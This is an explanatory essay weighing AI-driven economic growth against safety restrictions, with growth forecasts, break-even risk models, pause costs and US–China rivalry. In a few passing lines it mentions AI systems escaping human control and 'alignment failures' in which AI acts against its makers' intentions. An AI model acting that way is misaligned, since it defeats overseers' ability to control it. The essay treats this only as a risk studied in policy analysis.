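# Would governments give up AI-driven growth for safety? The evidence on economic gain, safety restrictions and great-power conflict

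## The choice governments face and how it can be studied

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to weigh its possible economic benefits against its possible harms. Some forecasters think AI could multiply the rate of economic growth. Some researchers fear that it could help someone build a biological weapon, escape human control, or set off a war between the United States and China. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or holding back the most capable systems until safety research catches up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), an economic model of competing AI firms, the heads of several rival companies soon supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort with a similar aim. No study directly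 shows whether any government would accept slower growth in return for safety.

A head of government might have to choose whether to adopt a rule that advisers say would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe but also lower growth. The advisers add that a rival state may not adopt it.

Two recent models estimate parts of this trade-off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which 18 months of very fast progress carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds a foreign competitor. Without one, companies in the leading country would coordinate on a tiny research effort (a share of 0.06%) and face a 6% chance of catastrophe at home. At that pace, a foreign competitor would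 overtake them after about 13.6 months. With the smallest effort that keeps them ahead to the end, the chance of catastrophe worldwide is 72%, including disasters the rival causes. These figures are not forecasts, since the inputs are illustrative, and *Prizes* also reports results for a starting risk of 25%. But they show how a limit strict enough to keep the risk at home low can also let a rival take the lead.

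*Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that a country that slows down alone may give up its position without making anyone safer. It also offers a precedent for something better from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union each opened missile sites to the other's inspectors.

### Terms

The level of output is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, usually measured as gross domestic product (GDP). The growth rate is the percentage by which that level rises from one year to the next. If a rule delays everything by one year in an economy growing at 2% a year, the economy is about 2% smaller at every later date than it would have been. If the rule instead takes 0.3 percentage points off growth every year, the economy is 3% smaller after ten years and about 14% smaller after fifty. A 0.3-point reduction is realistic in size, since the consultancy Capital Economics thinks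 AI investment added that much to US growth in 2025, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular*. Explosive growth means world output growing by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the modern rate. At 30% growth, a one-year delay would leave output 23% lower at any given date, although the economy would still reach each level of output one year later than it otherwise would have.

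A safety restriction is a rule that limits how people develop or use AI to prevent serious harm, such as a required audit, a licence, a limit on computing power or a pause. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments may need to restrain even systems that are not dangerous in themselves, because a weaker system that speeds up AI research could produce a dangerous successor. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running the finished model takes only a few, so a model is much harder for a government to control after release. This is why the strictest proposals restrict development, where the investment is.

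A denial measure is a rule meant to keep a technology from a rival state, such as an export control. A columnist in Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* calls for denial when writing that Chinese models will stay close behind American ones unless the United States does more to deny China advanced chips. Such a measure may reduce companies' sales, just as a safety restriction may. A government that imposes one shows that it will give up revenue to stay ahead, but this is little evidence of what it would give up for safety. In the United States, the dispute also involves a federal override, a national law that would cancel or block the AI laws of individual states.

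A great power is a state able to fight a major war against any other. In the AI debate, the term mainly means the United States and China. The Bennett School (2026), a policy institute at Cambridge, distinguishes these two from the "middle powers". It considers the picture of an arms race actively harmful for middle powers.

Finally, stated preference is what people say they would choose, and revealed preference is what their actual choices show. An article in Lawfare follows the declarations of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, from early enthusiasm about AI through a period of safety concerns to "prosperity-focused messaging". The declarations are good evidence of what leaders thought worth saying together, but much weaker evidence of what they would make sacrifices for. Choices can also mislead. Frieden (1999), in *Actors and Preferences in International Relations*, describes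 a firm that would most like an import quota but lobbies for a tariff because it knows the government would grant the tariff and refuse the quota. Judging by its lobbying alone, an observer would wrongly conclude that the firm prefers a tariff. Similarly, a government that would welcome a joint pause may race because it expects its rival to refuse one.

### Three trades

Arguments about "growth versus safety" tend to run three bargains together.

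One choice is whether to give up growth for protection against accidents and misuse. A government that does so gives up income to reduce the chance that an AI system does great damage, either because its makers lose control of it or because somebody uses it as a weapon. A government can face this choice even if it has no rival. Economists who model it look for the break-even risk, the largest chance of catastrophe that a decision-maker would accept in return for a given economic gain. This break-even risk depends heavily on risk aversion, a number (often written gamma) that measures how fast extra income loses value as people grow richer.

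Governments might also give up growth to lower the risk of war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to build AI far beyond human ability are also reasons to fear the race. If such a system would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and if states put survival first, then the state that is behind has reason to act before it is too late. It might start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later. The state that is ahead could promise not to use its future power, but it cannot make the promise credible, which political scientists call a commitment problem. The paper rightly lists great-power conflict separately from loss of control, since the two risks need different remedies. An audit that made an American system perfectly reliable would not reassure the Chinese government, but a limit that both countries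 observed might lower the risk of war even if AI never caused an accident.

In the remaining trade-off, a government gives up safety for an advantage over a rival, and income matters little. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that each month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. The Cold War powers also took risks to gain an advantage over each other rather than to get richer. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that pathogens escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories, and that false alarms from early-warning systems brought the two sides close to nuclear war.

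Evidence about one trade-off does not carry over to another. Voters who would accept lower incomes for fewer accidents might still refuse to let their country fall behind China.

### Why a refusal is hard to interpret

Suppose a president turns down a proposed pause. She may want to avoid losing income, jobs, investment or stock-market value at home, which is the growth motive. She may fear that a rival state would gain power from the delay, whatever the delay did to incomes, which is the rivalry motive. She may not believe in the danger, or she may be doing what a large industry asked of her. The public would see the same refusal in each case. Real leaders also give several reasons at once. When Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) quoted him saying both that "whoever wins AI wins" and that critics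 were bringing up "things that won't happen".

O'Mahoney (2015), in *Why Did They Do That?*, describes a general problem in the study of politics: nobody can directly perceive what someone else is thinking. He adds two complications that are relevant to AI. Reasons can overlap, so that a leader acts only because several of them favor the same action. They can also be nested, with each one a means to the next. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024) gives an example of nested reasons when it describes the common case against regulation, which it goes on to question. According to that argument, regulation raises costs and stifles innovation, and innovation drives the productivity that brings growth and, through growth, national power. For someone who reasons this way, growth and rivalry are hardly separate motives, because growth is how the country stays ahead.

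There is some reason to discount what leaders say. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* examines how officials and AI firms use national-security language strategically, and talk of China offers respectable cover for wanting to protect share prices. But O'Mahoney warns against assuming deceit without specific evidence of it. He cites a comparison of John F. Kennedy's public speeches with recordings of his private discussions in 1962, which found strikingly similar beliefs in both. He also doubts that people are generally more honest in private papers, since they manage impressions in private too. His rule is to prefer the reason that fits the widest range of independent evidence: the leader's statements to different audiences, the leader's other actions, and the situation the leader faced.

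For AI, the most useful observations are those in which one condition changes and the others stay put.

| Reason for refusing a pause | What should change the leader's mind | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Growth motive | Good evidence that the restriction costs little | Refusal even when the rival would join; readiness to sell the rival technology |
| Rivalry motive | A joint restriction with inspections, or a much longer lead | Willingness to lose revenue in order to keep technology from the rival |
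| Disbelief in the danger | A serious accident, or persuasive new evidence | Little interest in even the cheapest precautions |
| Pressure from industry | A change in what companies ask for | Exemptions that match companies' requests |

The forum post *Regulate or Compete?* raises the question of whether the American lead over China is large enough to make regulation that slows innovation tolerable. This comes close to proposing a test of whether rivalry explains a government's resistance to regulation. If the resistance did not change as the lead grew, fear of China would be a poor explanation for it.

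None of these tests is decisive. O'Mahoney discusses one that the political theorist Jon Elster proposed for the Iraq war. If the Bush administration truly believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, it should have protected its invading troops against them. But a sincere administration might have failed to do so because it planned badly. The refusal of September 2026 is also hard to interpret. It came a day after Amodei's call, which the heads of other large AI companies had endorsed. This counts against the simplest explanation based on industry pressure but does not rule it out, because a chief executive's essay may not reflect what investors and suppliers want. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

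Comparing countries helps a little to separate the growth motive from the rivalry motive. Britain is not a contender for the lead in AI, so the rivalry motive should be weaker there. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes how Rishi Sunak's government, short of sources of growth, put growth ahead of emerging risks in its policy paper of March 2023. But in the policy paper's foreword, the responsible minister hoped to make the country an "AI superpower", so rivalry may also have been a motive.

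### How much a restriction costs

All of this assumes that restrictions reduce growth, but some may not. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) estimates that a good set of pre-release tests costs about $235,000, or 0.12% of the cost of training Google's Gemini model. Wilson also argues that testing would raise trust and so encourage businesses to use AI, much as passengers fly because they expect aircraft to be safe. She was writing for an advocacy group and her figures are old, but the larger weakness is that they cover only the tests. If a model fails and its maker has to hold it back for six months, the delay would cost more than the tests.

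The argument about trust is plausible but unproven. *From tools to thieves* (2025) notes that distrust can lead people to use AI too little, and that too much trust is also harmful. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, thinks public attitudes could hold back adoption. According to OECD figures reported in Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’*, nearly 60% of people in the United States, Britain and Canada are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, and fewer than 10% of individuals use generative AI daily for work. It is unclear whether a safety rule would reassure those who are concerned, because people who worry about their jobs may not care how carefully a company tested the model.

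*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) cites estimates that regulatory restrictions lowered US growth by around 0.8% a year between 1980 and 2012. That would be a large loss, but the figure covers regulation of every kind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* draws on a review of environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness and some gains in cleaner technology. Neither body of research concerns AI, and audits and pauses are so different that one estimate could hardly apply to both. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that governance can redirect development as well as slow it, in which case part of the apparent loss is a shift to other kinds of development.

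Restrictions on AI may also cause some of their economic losses before a government imposes them, because investors anticipate them. The Nasdaq share index fell 5.5% in a day after the Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* attributed the fall to fears of closer scrutiny of data centres and slower AI development. Investors seem to have expected a larger effect than Capital Economics, which estimates that a 10% annual fall in AI spending would take only about 0.1% off US growth, according to CBS News.

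### Kinds of evidence

O'Mahoney observes that researchers can assume a motive, avoid the question of motive, or test for it. Formal modellers assume one, so they can work out what risk a growth-minded leader would accept, but not whether real leaders are growth-minded. Statistical studies of prosperity and war mostly avoid the question and look for patterns that hold whatever leaders' motives were. In surveys and exercises, people face the choice directly, but nothing real is at stake. Historical cases and governments' track records show choices with real consequences, but usually several motives were present at once.

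## Forecasts of AI growth and the argument that it would defeat regulation

Forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth differ by a factor of several hundred, mainly because forecasters disagree about how much human work AI will take over and whether it will speed up research.

The forecast by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is at the low end. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) predicts that AI will raise productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that firms could profitably hand to AI within the decade (about 4.6%) by the average saving on those tasks (about 14%). His calculation includes only savings on existing work. In 2023, Goldman Sachs economists assumed that AI would affect far more work and expected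 it to raise world output by about 7% over a decade, or about 0.7 percentage points a year.

Forecasts of explosive growth instead assume that AI can do almost any job. A country that grows richer can build more factories, but it cannot quickly produce more workers. If AI could do the workers' jobs, the country could expand its workforce by building more AI.

### From cheaper tasks to explosive growth

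The economist Robin Hanson modelled this idea in 2001 and found that growth could rise from about 4% a year to around 40% once machines did most jobs. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, later published a long assessment of the idea, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021). It begins with two conflicting trends. Income per person in the richest countries has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. But growth of world output has accelerated over the last 10,000 years. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%.

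Davidson attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI that could do both research and ordinary work would restore the loop, because extra output would pay for more AI systems. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

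Extrapolating from past growth would be weak evidence on its own, because one curve that fits the data well reaches infinite output by 2047. In a survey of economic experts that Davidson cites, all of them thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. He points out that the survey did not mention advanced AI or ask about extreme outcomes.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) models the loop as Y = AK^β, where Y is output, A is the level of technology, and K is everything that investment can increase, which now includes AI workers. The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to more K; if β is 1, doubling the machines and AI workers doubles output. Investment also improves technology, although each new idea is harder to find than the last. Even so, growth keeps accelerating if β plus the return to research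 effort exceeds 1. The best estimate of that return for the US economy is about 0.32, so β only has to exceed about 0.68.

Their next argument does not depend on new ideas. If the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, a digital worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 chip prices. The economy would then grow by more than 30% a year if people saved and invested about a fifth of their income, which is normal in Western countries. The result depends heavily on the guess about the brain. If the true figure is ten times higher, people would have to save all their income to reach that growth rate under the same formula. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the price of computing hardware has been halving about every two and a half years.

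They also consider the case in which AI cannot do every task. If a fraction f of tasks stays with humans, output can rise by a factor of up to f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ is a negative number, and a lower ρ means that a shortage of one task holds up the others more. With a tenth of tasks left to humans and ρ at −1, output could rise up to a hundredfold. This would be a one-time increase, and if it took longer than about 17 years, growth would average less than 30% a year. With a quarter of tasks left and ρ at −2, output could rise at most eightfold. Over thirty years, that is about 7% a year, which would be extraordinary but not explosive.

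Taking everything together, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues that these results follow almost automatically from the assumptions. It makes three main objections. First, the 0.32 return to research would probably fall towards zero if the number of AI researchers exploded. Second, even if a firm gets more efficient as it grows, the whole economy may not, because customers tire of one product and turn to another, for which the old ideas may be useless. Third, spending tends to shift towards whatever remains scarce, so the slowest sectors determine how fast the whole economy grows. The paper still predicts that AI will speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, before growth settles at a somewhat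 higher rate.

It is hard to say who is right about the return to research, because the estimate comes from an economy where humans did the research.

Evidence from 2026 fits either view so far. Korinek and McKelvey, in *Measuring the AI economy*, estimate that American AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. But *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), finds that productivity trends in the industries most exposed to AI have hardly changed. Experiments consistently show individual workers getting faster, but those gains have not yet shown up in productivity across whole industries. Other steps in production may be holding firms back, as the sceptics would expect. Another possible reason is that most firms still use AI very little. The productivity gains from earlier general-purpose technologies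 also came years after the investment.

### What a two-year delay would cost

The forecasts matter for safety policy because they determine how much growth a country would expect to give up by waiting. Suppose a government pauses AI for two years, and the economy grows at its usual 2% a year during the pause, then at the rate AI makes possible.

| Growth rate with AI | Output after ten years, no pause (today = 100) | Output after ten years, with pause | Loss in year ten | How much later the economy reaches a given level |
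|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 122 | 122 | none | no delay |
| 4% | 148 | 142 | 4% | 12 months |
| 10% | 259 | 223 | 14% | 19 months |
| 30% | 1,379 | 849 | 38% | 22 months |

If Acemoglu is right, a pause would reduce output very little, and a government that refuses one to protect growth is making a mistake. At 30% annual growth, a pause would reduce output in year ten alone by more than five times today's total output, but people would still be over eight times richer that year than they are now. How great a sacrifice this is depends on the decision-maker's risk aversion.

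### Why Erdil and Besiroglu expect regulation to fail

Erdil and Besiroglu treat regulation as one of the more serious obstacles to explosive growth. They write that governments could slow AI by limiting large training runs, requiring human supervision of AI in places such as courtrooms and hospitals, or using intellectual property law to withhold training data. But they argue that none of these restrictions is likely to last.

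They argue that AI that could replace most human labour might raise output by several orders of magnitude, far more than any recent invention. This would give governments a strong reason not to restrict it and companies a strong reason to get round any restriction. It might also give a state an overwhelming military advantage. Governments that expect this will not fully trust each other to hold back, so any agreement among them is likely to be imperfect.

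Training costs also fall over time. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. Even at the slower rate, if hardware prices also halve every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $350,000 in ten years. Regulators who can monitor a few giant data centres now would eventually have to monitor many small ones. The human brain learns with very little energy and data, which suggests that costs could fall much further.

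A restriction would therefore have to last for decades, cover most of the world and rely on ever closer surveillance. England's legal ban did not keep its textile machinery from spreading abroad. Erdil and Besiroglu think the best model for such a restriction is nuclear arms control, which has not stopped proliferation, rather than the regulation of nuclear power. They judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth.

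They concede that AI is easier to regulate than it was a decade earlier, because training now takes so much computing power, and they think limits on the very largest training runs would be enforceable for some time. They also accept that "large and visible alignment failures", in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions, could scare people into action. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, their summary for general readers, lists regulation among the strongest arguments against their forecast.

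The verdict also concerns only whether regulation could keep growth near its historical rate for several decades. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that rules may delay AI's economic effects, and a delay is all that most people who propose a pause want. Falling costs are also less of a problem for a short restriction, because they make older systems cheap while the newest ones still need a great deal of hardware.

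I find

 the nuclear comparison double-edged. States sought nuclear weapons for security, not income, while nuclear power was the technology with an economic prize, and governments did regulate it heavily. If anything, the comparison suggests that rivalry defeats restrictions more reliably than the wish for growth does. Erdil and Besiroglu combine the two motives, so their argument cannot show what a government with no rival would do.

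Regulation might also work without stopping AI altogether. Epoch AI concedes that explosive growth might not happen if people could not safely automate about a quarter of tasks and the remaining work depended closely on them. A law requiring human supervision of those tasks would have a similar effect. It might be easier to enforce than a limit on AI training, because hospitals and courts operate in the open.

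Timing is a further difficulty, because governments have to decide on restrictions before the enormous gains arrive. Their decisions therefore depend on the growth they expect and the growth they can already see.

### What AI adds to growth today

Estimates of AI's share of US growth in 2025 range from almost zero to 92%. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, produced the highest figure by counting all investment in information-processing equipment and software in the first half of the year. Rubinton and Patro (2026) estimated 39% in *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, an analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Goldman Sachs economists put the effect at "basically zero", according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026).

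Most of the gap comes from imports. GDP counts only what a country produces itself. When an American company buys a server assembled in Mexico, investment and imports both rise by the price of the server, so GDP barely changes. Computer equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and much of it comes from abroad.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by three Bank of Italy economists (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), gives the most careful account for 2025. After subtracting technology imports, they find that technology investment added about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points to annualised growth in the first three quarters, or around 20% of all growth over the period. An economist quoted by Fortune (2026) got a smaller share for the same months, 0.3 points out of 2.5. Carpinelli and colleagues got a share of about 40% for the first half of the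 year when they counted what technology industries produce instead of what companies invest. Neither method isolates AI from the rest of the technology sector.

AI's share of US growth seems to have risen in 2026, though it fluctuates a lot. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports Federal Reserve staff estimates that AI, net of imports, contributed 0.14 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025 and 0.73 points in the first quarter of 2026, about a third of that quarter's 2.1% growth. Knightley's analysis for the bank ING, *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026), also estimates about a third for 2026. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim in the Los Angeles Times' *As vote nears, Trump's AI gamble fuels economic uncertainty* that data-centre spending accounted for nearly all growth last winter and spring.

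US GDP growth reached 4.3% in the third quarter. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) cites analysts who calculate that imports of AI equipment reduced that figure by about 1.5 percentage points, and concludes that AI investment is holding growth back. That conclusion is mistaken if it rests on the import figure alone, because the same equipment also adds to GDP as investment.

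Although AI investment accounts for a third of growth, stopping it would presumably reduce growth by less than a third, because part of the money, labour and electricity would go back to other uses. Knightley notes that other business investment fell for six quarters in a row while technology spending soared, and thinks the boom crowded out some of that investment. A safety restriction that left existing data centres running would reduce growth by even less.

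### Share prices

AI accounts for a much larger share of the stock market than of GDP. CNA's *Tech set to still sway US stock market's course despite AI-driven swoon* (2026) reports that technology companies made up more than 35% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, even after a month-long sell-off that culminated in the week of the midterm elections. That figure excludes Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which the index places in other sectors. Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft alone accounted for over 21% of the index in October, according to Hindustan Times' *S&P 500 concentration hits record*, while the three largest companies of the mid-1980s reached 13.4%. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI-dependent companies make up about 70% of the Nasdaq 100, and that the president worried privately that public alarm about AI could jolt the markets.

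Share prices affect growth because people who feel richer spend more. Knightley estimates that households spend about 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, and that the rise in share prices since late 2022 is adding about 0.44 percentage points to GDP. He credits the entire rise to enthusiasm about AI, so AI's true contribution is probably lower. Still, if investors sold shares because they expected a restriction, as they seem to have done in November, spending would probably fall too. The richest fifth of households hold 72% of American wealth and would bear most of the direct loss.

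### Whether governments expect an AI boom

Politicians have used the growth figures to argue against regulation. In November 2025, Trump called AI investment a "Growth Engine" that state regulation threatened, Gizmodo reported. The Spokesman-Review describes his advisers drawing the same conclusion from the high estimates. Economists later revised or disputed several of those estimates, so a leader can sincerely defend growth that turns out to be much smaller than he thought.

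Official budget forecasts are far more cautious. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget projections for Congress, expected growth of around 2% a year over the next decade in its February 2026 outlook, with only a modest boost from AI. Worry about the national debt also suggests that people don't expect very fast growth. In the Los Angeles Times, the economist Kenneth Rogoff calls the debt's path "patently unsustainable". If the economy grew by 10% a year, the government could run a deficit of 6% of GDP indefinitely and its debt would settle at about two-thirds of GDP, and at 30% growth the debt would hardly matter.

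American budget officials show little sign of expecting anything like explosive growth. They can see an investment boom adding perhaps a third of an ordinary growth rate, and very high share prices. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument depends on governments resisting restrictions for the sake of a far larger gain, and no government has yet had to decide whether to give up a gain that large.

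## Models of one government weighing growth against catastrophe

Erdil and Besiroglu expect governments to resist restrictions on AI because the gains would be so large. Other economists have worked out how much danger a government ought to accept for such gains. They usually assume one well-meaning government that has no rival, values all its citizens equally and knows how likely a catastrophe is. If extra income loses value quickly enough as people grow richer, this government would hardly care whether AI made its citizens ten or a thousand times richer.

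### A worked example

Much of this work builds on a model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he starts from the value that Americans place on their lives. A typical figure is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 for each remaining year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times annual consumption.

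The example below is an illustration, simpler than Jones's own model. A government decides once whether to adopt AI. With probability 1 − δ everyone's income rises G-fold, and with probability δ everyone dies. Present income is 1, a year of life is worth v = 6 years' income, and death is worth 0. Risk aversion is γ (gamma). After the gain, a year of life is worth:

- u = v + ln G, if γ = 1
- u = v + (G^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), for any other γ

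The government breaks even when (1 − δ) × u equals v, so the break-even risk is δ = 1 − v/u. If income rises tenfold and γ is 2, u is 6.9 and the break-even risk is 1 − 6/6.9, or 13%.

| Income rises | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10% | 9% | 8% | 6% |
| 10-fold | 28% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| 100-fold | 43% | 23% | 14% | 8% |
| without limit | 100% | 25% | 14% | 8% |

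When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, so a large enough gain can justify almost any gamble. When γ is 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, and the total never reaches 1. Even unlimited income would therefore raise the value of a year of life from 6 to at most 7. A government would be risking 6 to gain at most 1, so it should refuse the gamble if the chance of losing is more than one in seven.

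This government would therefore accept little more danger if it expected AI to raise incomes a thousandfold instead of tenfold. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches the same conclusion with a more elaborate model. When risk aversion is above 1, the government in the model tolerates very little risk of extinction, however much AI speeds up growth. When risk aversion is 1 or below, it tolerates far more risk, and the size of the gain matters.

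The break-even risk therefore depends heavily on γ. Jones notes that most macroeconomic research uses values of 1 or more. A common middle estimate is 1.5, which gives a break-even risk of 19% for a tenfold gain and at most 25% however large the gain. These figures are high for a chance of killing everyone, and they assume a government that counts only the lives of its own citizens and compares AI with an economy that never grows again.

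The acceptable risk also depends on income. By the same formula, with γ at 2, people with half the average American income should accept a risk of up to 29% for unlimited riches, while people with twice the average should accept at most 7%. Jones concludes that poor people and poor countries have more reason to gamble. A model with one government and one average citizen leaves out this disagreement between rich and poor.

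### Jones's own numbers

Jones gives two versions of his model. In the first, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The government should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because at that point the 10% gain in consumption from another year of use only just offsets the 1% risk.

With γ at 1, the government would run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. With γ at 2, it would stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the government should never start, at either value of γ. A 2% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption is an expected loss of 12% of a year's consumption, which is more than the 10% gain. Jones says he made up both risk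 figures, and no expert today could measure the difference between them, though it determines whether the government should run the AI at all.

The second version replaces the annual figure with a single risk, which the government takes when it adopts AI. If it doesn't adopt AI, the economy grows at 2% a year. The table gives the largest risk the government should accept.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited income at once | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited income, death rate halved |
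|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

For unlimited income, Jones's limits at γ of 2 and 3 are respectively a half and a third of those in the worked example, because people in his model would grow much richer even without AI and so have less to gain from it. For comparison, he later cited a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A government with a γ of 2 that accepted either estimate should turn down 10% growth, though the decision would be close if the risk were 5%.

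### Longer lives

The conclusion reverses in the right-hand half of the table, where AI also cures enough disease to halve the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%. Life expectancy in the model doubles to 200 years, and the acceptable risk at γ of 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. Additional income loses value as people grow richer, but additional years of life do not, and Jones points out that they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

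Concern for future generations can make the government more or less cautious, depending on what AI brings. If AI brings only money, a government that gives the future more weight accepts less risk, because it has more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds that giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because so many future people would live longer. Such a government would be risking the existence of future generations to give them better lives, which many people would find repugnant. Jones acknowledges that the model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population.

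AI companies therefore have a stronger political argument when they promise medical advances than when they promise growth. The argument holds only if AI would extend lives by a lot and the government must accept the risk to get that benefit. A restriction that spared medical uses would weaken it.

### What a pause would have to achieve

Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, but delaying adoption would sacrifice much less of the economic gain. The forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* added the option of a pause to his model. Its author corrected a coding error in August 2025, and in the corrected version a pause is the best choice in some cases.

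The formula above gives a rough estimate of how much a pause must reduce risk to be worthwhile. Suppose that growth is 30% after the two-year pause described earlier, and that people discount the future at 2% a year, as in Jones's main case. With γ at 2, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about half a percentage point. With γ at 1, it has to lower the chance by about 2.5 points. If AI would also halve the death rate, the two-year delay would cause extra deaths equal to about 1% of the population, so the pause would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about one more point.

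These are low thresholds if the danger is anything like 10%. The harder problem is whether a pause would reduce the danger at all.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies that problem using the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which the risk is 75% at full speed. In the model, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research for up to a year, then follows its original development schedule. Because computing power quadruples in a year, the delayed schedule needs only an eighth of the company's computers instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The risk falls to 8%. Customers get nothing for the first two years and lose 13% of the value of the service over five years.

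If those figures were even roughly right, the choice of γ would hardly matter. But nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, and Gan infers it from the forecasters' judgements. Gan tests whether a regulator could cap the risk at about 1% a month and still limit the delay to a year. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as those judgements imply, no policy could do both. Slowing down without learning anything could even increase the danger, because people would spend more months with systems that are already risky.

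### Spending on safety

A government could also keep AI and pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a death rate of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

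In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1% risk of catastrophe over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the government should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even if it gives no weight to future generations. This would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The average recommended spending was 8.1% of GDP a year. In 65% of the runs, the government should spend at least 1% of GDP, which is nearly $300 billion a year for the United States. In a third, it should spend nothing, usually because the risk was tiny or the money achieved little.

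The value of a life is the most certain number in this calculation, and the effect of the spending is the least certain. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he could not give an exact figure. It is also unclear whether an AI safety programme could usefully spend even $300 billion a year. The Covid comparison shows that a rich society will give up income to avoid death when the danger is visible, but it is weaker evidence about governments because much of the lost output came from individuals who cut back on their own activity.

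### Whether faster growth could lower the risk

Jones's comparison treats the world without AI as safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, already exist. If each year at the present level of technology carries some risk, a society that stops developing will eventually have a catastrophe. Faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage.

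As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a sensible government spends a larger share of income on safety. In the model, risk therefore rises at first and later falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have also found it in models of pollution and income. If γ is 1 or less, extra consumption remains so valuable that even the best policy eventually leads to catastrophe.

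Some evidence suggests that societies behave this way. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the models as consistent with the data and interprets the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy as a turn towards safety.

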